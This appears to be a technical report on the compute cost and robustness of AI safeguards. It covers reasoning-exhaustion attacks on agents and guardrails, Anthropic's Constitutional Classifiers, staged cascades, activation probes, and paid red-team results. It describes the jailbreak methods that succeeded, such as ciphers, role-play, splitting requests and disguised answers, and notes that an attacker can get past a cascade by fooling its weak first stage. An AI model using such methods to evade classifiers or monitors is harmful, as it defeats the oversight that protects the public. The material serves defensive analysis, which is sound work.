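| Gemini 2.5 | 160 | 6,120 | 450 | 5,820 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 220 | 4,450 | 550 | 3,190 |
| GPT-5 | 150 | 2,940 | 560 | 3,610 |
| Claude 3.7 | 140 | 2,870 | 340 | 1,710 |

The attack increased o1's reasoning tokens 46-fold with short passages and 13-fold with long articles. It added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiples differ mainly because o1's normal reasoning traces are shorter with short passages. Both multiples overstate the increase in price, because customers also pay for input tokens. If an output token costs four times as much as an input token, the price of a question to o1 rises about 33-fold with short passages and 3.7-fold with long articles.

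The effect varied widely among coding agents. Reasoning tokens rose by a factor of 1.1 to 2.8 for Claude Code, about 4 for OpenAI's Codex and 10 to 13 for OpenCode, an open-source agent running the Kimi K2.6 model. The code that all three wrote still passed every test. In Claude Code's worst case, output tokens rose by a factor of 4.2, more than reasoning tokens did. Kumar and colleagues note that the agents wrote extra files to solve the planted problems. Newer models were no more resistant to the attack. Under attack, Anthropic's Fable 5 used about 3,900 reasoning tokens, more than twice as many as Claude 3.7.

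The attacker can also be the user. For *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short, natural-sounding prompts that lead to very long reasoning traces. Across ten models, these prompts used six to seven times as many tokens as ordinary questions. In a simulated server with a limit of 32,000 tokens per response, malicious prompts made up 10% of requests but took 64.3% of the computing time, and the server handled about half as many ordinary requests per minute. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, their share of computing time fell to 27.4%.

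If malicious requests are a fraction f of the traffic and each takes m times as long as an ordinary one, their share of computing time is

$$\frac{fm}{fm + (1-f)}$$

Judging from the simulated shares, a malicious request took about 16 times as long as an ordinary one under the higher limit and 3.4 times as long under the lower one. These figures are rough because the simulation used only about 100 requests and its server handled them one at a time, whereas real servers process many together.

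Attackers can also target the defense itself. Some agents use a guardrail, a second model that reviews each proposed action and writes out an analysis before giving a verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) made such guardrails use 13 to 63 times as many tokens. In one multi-agent system, a single check took more than 12 minutes.

If the guardrail's check has a time limit, the operator must choose what the agent does when time runs out. If the agent goes ahead, the attacker has bypassed the guardrail, and if it stops, the attacker has shut the agent down. Zhou and colleagues tried both policies on ten shopping tasks. The agent completed five of them when it was not under attack. Under attack, it submitted a payment that no guardrail had reviewed when the policy was to go ahead, and completed only three tasks when the policy was to stop.

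### Limiting what an attacker can spend

A model that relies on longer reasoning for its defense needs a high token limit, and an attacker can make it use up to that limit on one response. The exposure is the difference between this limit and normal use. In Liu and colleagues' tests, simple factual questions took an average of 1,222 reasoning tokens, so a limit of 32,000 would let an attacker make the trace about 26 times longer. An operator could close the gap by making every request use the full limit, but ordinary requests would then use as many tokens as an attack.

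A lower limit on reasoning tokens reduces the exposure but also some of the robustness. QwQ-32B gained an average of 5.5 percentage points against prompt injection from each doubling of its reasoning budget. Halving the limit from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 might therefore give up about that much, while also halving the largest possible loss per response. Whether this is a good trade depends on who pays for the extra tokens. The provider pays if it charges a flat subscription, while under per-token pricing the cost falls on the developer whose agent read the planted text.

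Attempts to detect these attacks have worked poorly. Liu and colleagues checked both the prompt and the first 2,000 tokens of output, and caught 1.6% of their malicious prompts. Kumar and colleagues tested three guardrail products, none of which flagged any of their attacks. This is unsurprising because a problem that takes a lot of work to solve doesn't violate any content rule.

Rewording the retrieved text before the model read it worked better. On questions about long stories, a general-purpose attack had made the reasoning trace about six times its normal length. After rewording, the trace was half its normal length, and an attack tailored to the surrounding text raised it by only half. Using another model to filter out irrelevant text stopped the tailored attack but not the general one. Accuracy was lower with either defense than in normal use. But in the same comparison, accuracy rose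 from 60% to 100% under attack with no defense, so the accuracy figures deserve little weight. Both defenses add a model call to every request that retrieves text.

Kumar and colleagues also suggest setting the reasoning effort from the user's question alone, before the model sees any outside material, so that a planted problem can't raise it. They didn't test this, and it would probably suit factual questions better than coding, where much of the difficulty is in the files.

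In their survey *Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that most existing remedies for excessive reasoning are designed to shorten traces in normal use, not under attack. They argue for security budgets that also cover tool calls and tasks with many steps. A limit on each response does little if an attacker can make an agent take 50 steps instead of five. Operators should therefore limit the tokens that each user and task can consume, as well as the number of requests.

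For checks that run on every action, the operator can avoid much of this exposure by using a classifier that returns a score without first writing an analysis. An attacker can still lengthen the input, but the classifier has no reasoning trace to extend.

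## Working out the cost of input and output classifiers

An operator has to pay to run a safeguard classifier on every request, even if it returns only a score. The estimate should include the extra compute, any delay the user notices, and the harmless requests that the classifier blocks. Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are a useful example because Sharma and colleagues published their refusal rates and explained how they estimated the compute. They tested two very different systems. People attacked one for thousands of hours, but the 23.7% overhead applies to the other.

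### From written rules to trained classifiers

The method starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary English that sorts content into harmful and harmless categories. In the one for chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is harmful and explaining high-school chemistry is harmless. A language model that hasn't been trained to refuse then writes requests and answers in every category. Sharma and colleagues create more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and rewriting them as known jailbreaks. They add ordinary harmless text from contractors and train the classifiers on all of it.

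The harmless rules matter as much as the harmful ones. Including examples generated from them improved robustness by more than 40%. Without these examples, a classifier has trouble telling a chemistry lesson from a weapons recipe, so the operator has to set a lenient threshold to avoid blocking students, which lets more attacks through.

The input classifier reads the whole prompt and outputs its classification as a single token. The output classifier reads only the model's answer, so an attacker could evade it with a prompt that tells the model to answer in code. The input classifier is therefore also trained to block prompts that try to set up such a code.

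### Stopping an answer midway

Chat services usually show an answer while the model is still writing it, so a classifier that waits for the end would either delay the whole answer or act too late. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the output classifier to predict, after every token, whether the complete answer will turn out to be harmful. For an answer $t_{1:T}$ of T tokens, the training loss is

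$$\mathcal{L}(y, t_{1:T}) = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}(t_{1:T}) + \sum_{T'=1}^{T} \mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y,\; p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'})\big)$$

The label y is 1 if the full answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't, and p is the classifier's estimated probability that y is 1 after the first T′ tokens. The binary cross-entropy $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is −log p for a harmful answer and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, so it grows as p moves away from y. The sum adds this penalty over every position in the answer. The other term, weighted by λ, is the ordinary next-token prediction loss, included to discourage overfitting.

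The definition of p changes during training. If $s_\tau$ is the classifier's raw score after τ tokens, then

$$p(y=1 \mid t_{1:T'}) = (1-\omega)\, s_{T'} + \omega \max_{\tau \le T'} s_\tau$$

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. By the end, the estimate is the highest score so far. This matches how the service uses the classifier, since it stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold and can't reverse that decision. Suppose a harmless answer scores 0.7 at its 50th token and 0.1 everywhere else. With ω at 0, the penalty for the false alarm is −log 0.3, or about 1.2, and counts once. With ω at 1, it counts again at every later token, so training pushes much harder against brief false alarms. Starting with the maximum would make training unstable, because only the highest-scoring token would then provide a learning signal.

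Stopping an answer midway helps only if it happens early enough. The researchers took 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts and cut each one off where the output classifier would have stopped it. In 117 cases, or 1.17%, the part a user would already have seen was harmful. Faults in the surrounding software can also delay the stop. During the human tests, a bug let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant seemed for a while to have found a universal jailbreak.

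### The prototype that people attacked

Sharma and colleagues built both prototype classifiers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and used them to guard the same model. They invited 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that worked on all ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417).

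Nobody found a universal jailbreak. None of the 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail an unrestricted model gives. Nine reports met that standard on more than six questions. When answers needed full detail, the best participant succeeded on six questions across all of their reports. More than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question, and only four on the hardest.

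The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic. Refusing that much makes a system much harder to attack, so this result shows that such a defense is possible, but not that a usable version would be as robust.

To see what each part contributed, the researchers replayed a random tenth of the participants' prompts against different versions of the system.

| Version | Attack success |
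|---|---|
| No safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The starting rate is low, probably because many participants had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the classifiers, so the answers no longer counted as harmful. The classifiers clearly added much more than safety training did, but the prompts were fixed, and someone who faced only the input classifier would have written different ones.

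Willison was disappointed that the contest aimed only for universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on some of the questions also reveals a gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because they expect a novice to need reliable help with nearly every step of a long process. In their simplified model, someone with an unguarded model completes each step with 95% probability. Based on the best participant's results, someone facing the classifiers gets a full answer 60% of the time and otherwise a partial one, which is enough for a 50% chance:

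$$0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$$

This makes the chance of finishing about three times lower over five steps and about 36,000 times lower over 50. Willison's objection is therefore stronger for short tasks than for long ones. Both figures also depend on the steps being independent and on nobody recovering from a mistake by asking again.

### The later system

The system with the 23.7% overhead used classifiers made from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller and cheaper model, and covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with thousands of generated jailbreak prompts, including some of a kind absent from the classifiers' training data. They kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training, which helps explain why 86% of them also worked on Claude without classifiers. Anthropic reports a success rate of 4.4% with classifiers.

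| | Prototype | Later system |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers made from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Subjects covered | four types of weapon | chemical weapons |
| Attackers | about 183 active people | generated prompts |
| Main result | no universal jailbreak | success fell from 86% to 4.4% |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | about 44% | 0.38 points more than without classifiers |
| Published overhead | – | 23.7% |

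Safety training alone let through 14% of attacks in the replay of the participants' prompts but blocked 14% in the automated test, so the two 14% figures have opposite meanings.

### Where the 23.7% comes from

Anyone can redo the overhead estimate from token counts and prices. Sharma and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts and answers from Claude.ai traffic and found averages of 19,323 input tokens and 607 output tokens. They applied Anthropic's per-token customer prices. Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Haiku on AWS Trainium2 and model distillation in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) lists Haiku's corresponding prices as $0.80 and $4.

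| Step | Tokens | Price per million | Cost per 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet reads the prompt | 19,323 | $3.00 | $57.97 |
| Sonnet writes the answer | 607 | $15.00 | $9.11 |
| Input classifier reads the prompt | 19,323 | $0.80 | $15.46 |
| Input classifier writes its verdict | 1 | $4.00 | under $0.01 |
| Output classifier reads the answer | 607 | $0.80 | $0.49 |

The classifiers add $15.95 to the model's cost of $67.08. This 23.8% increase is within 0.1 percentage points of the published figure. At Sonnet's output price, $15.95 would pay for about 1,060 extra reasoning tokens per request.

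Almost all of the classifier cost comes from reading prompts. The output classifier adds only 0.7% to the cost of serving the model. In the replay test, adding it to the input classifier cut attack success from 2% to 0.5%. Those results come from the larger prototype classifiers, so the comparison is loose, but the output classifier seems to add a lot of protection for its cost. A test of the output classifier alone would show how much of the protection an operator could get for that 0.7%.

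### How the overhead changes with the conversation

Ignoring the single verdict token, the calculation simplifies to

$$\text{overhead} \approx r \times \frac{N + M}{N + gM}$$

where N is the number of input tokens and M the number of output tokens. The ratio r is the classifier's input price divided by the model's, and g is the model's output price divided by its input price. For Haiku guarding Sonnet, r is 0.267 and g is 5. The table shows the overhead for four kinds of request and four values of r. All but the Claude.ai average are invented.

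| Request | r = 1 | r = 0.267 | r = 0.09 | r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short question, long answer (200 in, 1,000 out) | 23.1% | 6.2% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Short question, medium answer (500 in, 500 out) | 33.3% | 8.9% | 3.0% | 0.7% |
| Claude.ai average (19,323 in, 607 out) | 89.1% | 23.8% | 8.0% | 1.8% |
| Long document, short answer (100,000 in, 500 out) | 98.0% | 26.1% | 8.8% | 2.0% |

The overhead is lowest when the answer is long compared with the prompt, because the model's output tokens cost five times as much as its input tokens, while the output classifier only reads. With the same classifiers, a service that summarizes long documents would therefore have a higher percentage overhead than one that writes stories from short prompts. The overhead also changes with prices. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* lists the later small model at $1 per million input tokens. Using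 it to guard a model at Sonnet's old price would raise the overhead for average Claude.ai traffic to 29.7%.

A reasoning model lowers the percentage overhead without making the classifiers cheaper. If Sonnet wrote 4,500 tokens of hidden reasoning before an average answer, the cost of serving that answer would double and the overhead would fall to 11.8%. If the output classifier also read the reasoning, the overhead would be 14.5%. Operators should therefore record the classifier cost per request as well as the percentage when comparing systems.

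Caching, which stores the results of processing text for reuse, can matter even more. Sharma and colleagues assume that the operator caches the classifiers' fixed instructions. But the calculation counts the whole prompt for both the model and the input classifier, including earlier turns that a cache might hold. Suppose 90% of an average prompt is in the model's cache and cached tokens are free. The overhead is then about 14% if the classifier also has a working cache, and about 107% if it has to reread everything.

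The estimate also assumes that the output classifier processes the finished answer all at once. A classifier that reads the answer token by token as it is generated may use the hardware less efficiently. Charging for those tokens at Haiku's output price, as a rough upper figure, raises the overhead to 26.7%. Customer prices are also only a stand-in for compute, since profit margins may differ between models.

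### Larger classifiers and better training data

The column for r = 1 is for a classifier that costs as much per token as the model it guards. By this method, the prototype would have had an overhead of about 89%. Sharma and colleagues compared the later system with three alternatives that used an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions as the classifier. Two of these, one with instructions only and one with 32 examples added, would also have had an overhead of about 89%. Their overheads are the same because the calculation treats cached instructions as free. In the third, Sonnet reasoned step by step before each verdict, writing an average of 233 tokens about the prompt and 250 about the answer, which raises the overhead to almost exactly 100%.

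The Haiku classifiers were more robust than all three, at about a quarter of the cost. Training for the task evidently made up for the smaller size.

A larger model still helps when the training is the same. Sharma and colleagues trained classifiers from five sizes of model in the Claude 3 Sonnet series, and the larger ones consistently caught more attacks at a fixed rate of false alarms. Larger input classifiers also lost less accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, which matters because attackers will look for new ones.

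The smaller classifiers in Cunningham, Peng and colleagues' *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* cost about 25%, 9%, 2% and 0.6% as much to run as the largest one. For average Claude.ai traffic, moving from the 9% model to the 25% model would raise the overhead from about 8% to 22%.

More training data and more ways of varying it also improved robustness, and the developer pays for those only once. An improved Haiku version, which covered the same four types of weapon as the prototype, had lower attack success on the replayed prompts and refused only about 1.74% of ordinary traffic. Better training may explain this result. The participants had not attacked that version directly, so its advantage could shrink if they did. Still, a developer should probably improve the data before paying to run a larger classifier on every request.

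### Delay

A classifier can use a lot of compute without making the user wait. Cunningham and colleagues note that a small input classifier can run alongside the main model while the model processes the prompt, so it doesn't have to delay the first word of the answer. A separate output classifier can start only after the model has produced a token, and it adds at least the time of one classifier pass.

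A classifier that reasons before giving its verdict is much slower. At an assumed 50 tokens per second, the step-by-step version would take almost five seconds to write its 233 tokens about each prompt. If the operator holds back the answer until the verdict arrives, users wait that long on every request.

Avoiding delay also reduced accuracy somewhat. Sharma and colleagues found that output classifiers were more accurate when they generated a verdict in words, as the input classifier does, than when they produced a running score. The researchers chose the score because it made streaming simpler.

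An operator should measure the time to the first visible token with and without the classifiers, the speed of the answer after that, and how much harmful text appears before the classifiers stop the response. Averages can hide a problem, so the operator should also report the slowest few percent of requests separately.

### False refusals

The operator chooses the false refusal rate by setting the thresholds. Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds and kept the pair that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. In a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the later system's refusal rate was 0.38 percentage points higher than that of Claude without classifiers. That is about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic reports that the difference was not statistically significant. At a million conversations a day, the same rate would mean 3,800 extra refusals daily.

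A working chemist would also be wrongly refused much more often than the 0.38% average. On 1,000 harmless conversations about chemistry, the classifiers blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that Claude refused by itself. They wrongly blocked 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and university knowledge, and 26% of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of robustness, so more compute can reduce false refusals as well as successful attacks.

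The tradeoff remained in 2026. Anthropic deliberately had Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers block a wider range of harmless requests to be more confident of catching dangerous ones.

### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get a guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got it to answer all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and paid the four winners $55,000 in total. Participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Successful attempts mostly used ciphers, role-play, substitutes for telltale words, and prompt injection.

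The 339 participants in the announcement were only those who had already got past the classifiers on the first question, according to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025). Partial jailbreaks were therefore common, as Willison had feared, but universal ones were rare. The four people who completed every question each needed at least 33 hours, and averaged 50. After succeeding on seven questions, they still needed at least three more hours for the last one.

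Their successful answers were also less complete. Averaged over the eight questions, the answers scored about 69% of what an unrestricted model scored for detail. Participants moved on as soon as they passed a question, so they might have scored higher if they had kept trying. Other conditions helped them, since an automatic grader told them when an answer was good enough and Anthropic didn't update the classifiers during the week. The results don't include this version's overhead or refusal rate, so we can't weigh those 50 hours of resistance against either one.

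### First use in a released model

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with these classifiers in regular use. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the classifiers initially covered only biological weapons and that vetted customers could get exemptions for legitimate work. It calls the compute overhead "moderate" but gives no number.

Anthropic warned that the released system might be less robust than the one in the public challenge, because it used smaller classifiers and aimed for fewer false refusals. In automated tests, a version close to release blocked 99.7% of 10,000 prompts made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 biology questions. It also blocked 98.3% of attacks collected from people who had tested an early version, compared with 93.1% for the prototype that had withstood thousands of hours of attacks. Both tests used fixed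 attacks, so they don't rule out a weakness that an adaptive attacker would find.

The same report shows that fixing such weaknesses can also increase false refusals. The researchers took the earlier half of a set of about 16,000 attack prompts, had a language model write variations on them, and retrained the classifier. Retraining took less than an hour and cut attack success on the later half from 11% to 0.53%, but false refusals on graduate-level biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. An operator who patches often should measure false refusals after every patch.

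Later attacks exposed more serious gaps. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to a 2025-type system with an input classifier built from Claude 3.5 Haiku and a smaller output classifier. Four of them yielded answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail of an unrestricted model's, and finding one took an average of 27 hours by the attackers' estimates. The attackers split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces or had the model disguise its answer. Two such attacks also lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of graduate-level science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other.

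The output classifier uses so little compute because it does not process the prompt, but this can let through disguised answers whose meaning the prompt would reveal. The 2026 successor processes the prompt and answer together, yet Anthropic puts its overhead at only about 1%.

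## Lowering the cost with staged classifiers and probes

Most requests to a chat service are obviously harmless, so an operator wastes money by having a capable classifier read all of them. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which Anthropic's researchers published in January 2026, describes how they removed most of that waste. The table lists the systems they built along the way. Costs cover only the safeguards and are relative to the older design, which used separate input and output classifiers, so 3.5 does not mean 3.5% of the cost of serving the model.

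| System | Model guarded | Relative cost | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Production system with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

### Reading the answer together with the question

An exchange classifier examines the prompt and the answer together, because attackers had found ways to get harmful material past classifiers that examined them separately. It first assesses the prompt alone, then reads the answer in small batches while the model writes it, with the prompt still in its context. The researchers let their existing input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, continue reading into the answer, so they didn't have to train a new one.

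This made the safeguards 50% more expensive, because a Haiku-sized model now read the answers instead of a smaller one. Based on token prices and the average lengths of Claude.ai prompts and answers, reading the answers should add only about 3% to the cost of reading the prompts. Prompt caching and the less efficient reading of answers in batches may explain the gap. Operators who rely on token prices alone could therefore greatly underestimate the cost of a streaming classifier.

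### Escalating only the suspicious exchanges

To reduce compute, the researchers put a small classifier in front of a larger one built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger one, which decides whether to block them. Because a false alarm in the first stage leads only to a second check, the researchers could set a low threshold. The threshold they chose flagged the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collections and sent about 10% of all traffic to the second stage.

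If the first stage costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and a fraction f of exchanges reaches the second, the average cost is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

Cunningham and colleagues used this formula in 2025, counting only harmless traffic in f because they assumed attacks were too rare to affect the average. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute as the large one. With $c_1 = c_2/3$ and f = 10%, the average is 0.43 $c_2$, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, the same share that *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports. Even if no exchanges were escalated, the average would still be a third of $c_2$, so further savings required a first stage that used much less compute.

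Unlike a single classifier, a cascade stops an attack only if both stages recognize it. If the first stage escalates 98% of attacks and the second catches 98% of those, the system catches 96%. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an attacker who can reliably fool the weak first stage never has to get past the strong one. On their fixed test prompts, though, some cascades did slightly better than the strong classifier alone, because the weak classifier screened out harmless prompts that the strong one would have wrongly flagged.

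### Reusing the guarded model's own computation

The guarded model has to process every request anyway. At each layer, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which contain a good deal of information about the text. Ri and colleagues used a linear probe to predict refusals from activations. An operator can train the same kind of probe to detect harmful content, and running the probe is the only extra computation each request needs.

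Cunningham and colleagues compared several probes and separate classifiers for detecting harmful prompts about biological weapons. They trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts and tested on about 6,500 harmful ones, including some from the people who had attacked Anthropic's first prototype. One probe scored every token and used the highest moving average of those scores. It did better than a separate classifier that used 2% as much compute as the guarded model, but worse than one that used 9%. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than the smallest classifier.

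They also retrained only the model's last layer as a classifier. It used an estimated 4% or so of the guarded model's compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier that used 25%. The 4% estimate is only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the model's design confidential. Retraining more layers brought no clear improvement. Using either the probe or the retrained layer as the first stage of a cascade cut total compute more than tenfold without a significant loss of accuracy. However, nobody had attacked these classifiers directly, and the human-written prompts came from attacks on other models.

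The 2026 probe reads both the prompt and the answer, and uses activations from every layer. For each token, it multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. With L layers and d activations per layer, this takes about 2Ld operations. *Constitutional Classifiers++* gives the example of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, with L = 46 and d = 4,096:

$$2Ld = 2 \times 46 \times 4{,}096 \approx 377{,}000$$

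A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. Even a probe ten times larger would add negligible compute.

### Training a probe to judge unfinished answers

A probe that scores every token will sometimes give a harmless one a very high score. The researchers therefore average the raw scores $z_t$ over the latest 16 tokens:

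$$\bar z_t = \frac{1}{16}\sum_{k=0}^{15} z_{t-k}$$

A positive average means the probe classifies the exchange as more likely harmful than not. Much shorter or longer windows worked worse. The deployed system instead uses an exponential moving average, which has a similar effect but requires storing only one number.

Training the probe is also difficult because each label describes a whole exchange, while the probe has to judge an answer before it is complete. Suppose two answers to the same question begin with the same harmless paragraph, and then only one becomes dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe to call that paragraph harmful in one case and harmless in the other, so it would learn to give the paragraph a probability near 50%.

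The researchers avoid this by giving each position in the exchange a weight $w_t$ that depends on its score:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}\big(y, \sigma(\bar z_t)\big), \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}/\tau}}$$

Here y is the label, σ converts a score into a probability, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is the same penalty for wrong predictions as in the first system. The weights add up to 1, and the highest scores get most of the weight. The constant τ, which the researchers set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on those scores.

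Suppose a dangerous answer has smoothed scores of −4, −4, −4 and 3. The last score gets 99.7% of the weight, so the probe is barely penalized for judging the opening harmless, and the loss is about 0.06. With equal weights, the loss would be about 3. If the answer were harmless, the same scores would give a loss of about 3, because nearly all the weight falls on the false alarm, whereas equal weights would give only 0.8. This weighting suits a streaming service, where a single alarm stops the answer and the probe should raise one only once harm has appeared.

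This loss worked better on fixed attacks than the first system's loss, which also emphasized the highest score. Training without smoothing or weighting gave the worst results in the main comparison.

### Why the probe and the classifier work better together

The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose attacks they had never used for training. With all layers, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe beat the small classifier from the two-stage cascade and nearly matched the larger one built from Haiku 4.5. Combining its scores with those of the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone. In the production system, the final score for an escalated exchange is

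$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

Averaging two scores helps most when their errors differ. In the simplest case, both scores have error variance $s^2$ and their errors have correlation ρ, so the error variance of the average is

$$\frac{s^2(1+\rho)}{2}$$

Averaging two scores removes 5% of the variance if their correlation is 0.9, and 25% if it is 0.5. On the red-teamers' exchanges, the probe's scores agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other, although all three were trained on similar data. A plausible reason is that the probe uses the guarded model's own representation of the text, while each separate classifier builds its own.

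The researchers chose the best weights for each pair using the test data, which favors the combinations. But equal weights did almost as well for the probe and the Haiku classifier, so the improvement on these attacks is probably real. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often. The test also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, only slightly more than the average length of a Claude.ai prompt and answer.

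It is less clear how well a probe withstands a direct attack, and tests with fixed prompts can't settle the question. Anthropic argues that manipulating a model's internal activations is much harder than manipulating its output. But Cunningham and colleagues had earlier raised the possibility that probes might be relatively weak under direct attack because they are part of the model being attacked.

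### What the production system costs

In the production system, the probe screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to the Haiku 4.5 classifier. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the formula reduces to f × $c_2$. The researchers say the new second-stage classifier alone cut the exchange classifier's compute by two-thirds, from 150 to 50 on their scale. The table compares the formula's predictions with the compute figures they report.

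| System | Formula with $c_2$ = 50 | Reported | Formula with $c_2$ = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage cascade | 21.7 | 27.8 | 27.7 |
| Production system | 2.8 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Both reported compute figures are over a quarter higher than predicted. A second-stage figure of about 64 would match both, so the new classifier may have reduced compute by closer to 2.3-fold than threefold. Either way, the probe accounts for most of the fortyfold reduction relative to the exchange classifier, because sending only 5.5% of traffic to the second stage divides that stage's compute by 18.

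Anthropic puts the overhead at roughly 1% of the cost of serving Claude Opus 4 traffic, compared with 23.7% for the first system. The percentages aren't directly comparable because the first system guarded a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At that model's prices, running Haiku 4.5 on all average Claude.ai traffic would add 29.7% to the serving cost, so running it on 5.5% of it would add about 1.6%, the price of about 73 extra reasoning tokens per request. The true overhead could be higher if token prices understate the cost of reading answers in batches, or if escalated exchanges are longer than average.

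An attacker could raise the operator's costs by sending requests that trigger the probe, since each would cost about 18 times the average. The increase is limited, though, because no exchange can cost much more than running the large classifier on it, and a single-stage design would run that classifier on every exchange.

The production system refuses 0.05% of queries, about a third less than the 0.073% of production traffic refused by the researchers' own version of the older design. Anthropic describes 0.05% as an 87% drop from the first system's 0.38%, but the 0.38% was the increase in refusals over Claude without classifiers, not the total share of queries refused. Both the exchange classifier and the two-stage cascade refused less than the production system does.

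### Twenty-one serious failures in 1.7 million queries

The researchers also say that the production system is the most robust of the four. They paid people to attack each system, then divided the number of serious failures by the number of queries. A failure was serious if the attack got answers to at least six of eight forbidden questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

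With so few failures, chance has a large effect on these rates. If failures are rare and independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution. The usual 95% interval runs from the average at which the observed count or more would occur 2.5% of the time to the average at which the observed count or fewer would. For the production system's single failure, the upper limit λ solves

$$e^{-\lambda}(1+\lambda) = 0.025$$

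This gives λ ≈ 5.57. Dividing by 198,000 queries gives 28 failures per million. The table shows the same calculation for all four systems.

| System | Failures | Queries | Failures per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
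| Production system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The intervals overlap so much that a true rate of 15 per million would fit all four systems. Overlap alone doesn't rule out a difference, so it helps to compare the oldest and newest systems directly. Together they had 14 failures, and the production system received 22% of their combined queries. If their true rates were equal, the production system would have had at most one of those failures about 15% of the time.

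Pooling the three systems that read the question and answer together gives somewhat stronger evidence. They had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the true rates were equal, the separate classifiers would have had at least 13 of the 21 failures about 4.5% of the time. This modestly supports the exchange design, although the evidence is weaker because the grouping was chosen after seeing the results. The counts are too small to rank the three systems. Separating rates of 8.8 and 5.1 per million queries by two standard errors would take about 4 million queries per system, 20 times as many as the production system received. The cost reduction is much better established. Even if the reported 3.5 were too low by a factor of two, the production system would cost less than a tenth as much as the separate classifiers.

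The tests also changed from system to system. For the last two systems, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions and gave participants the old questions and grading criteria for practice. They raised the top reward to $35,000 and paid less for attacks that worked on fewer questions. An attack that gets answers to six questions counts as a serious failure, so paying less for it may have reduced the number of serious failures. The practice material may have increased it. The guarded models also differed, though the researchers doubt that this mattered much.

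Discovery times are no more conclusive. The production system's only failure took 30 hours to find, longer than the quickest failure of any other system. But the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be faster than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break.

In an estimated 1,736 hours of work, nobody found an attack that got the production system to answer all eight questions in the required detail. At 95% confidence, the true rate could still be as high as one such attack per 580 hours. Nobody in the paid program found one against the two-stage cascade either, but experts outside the program did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

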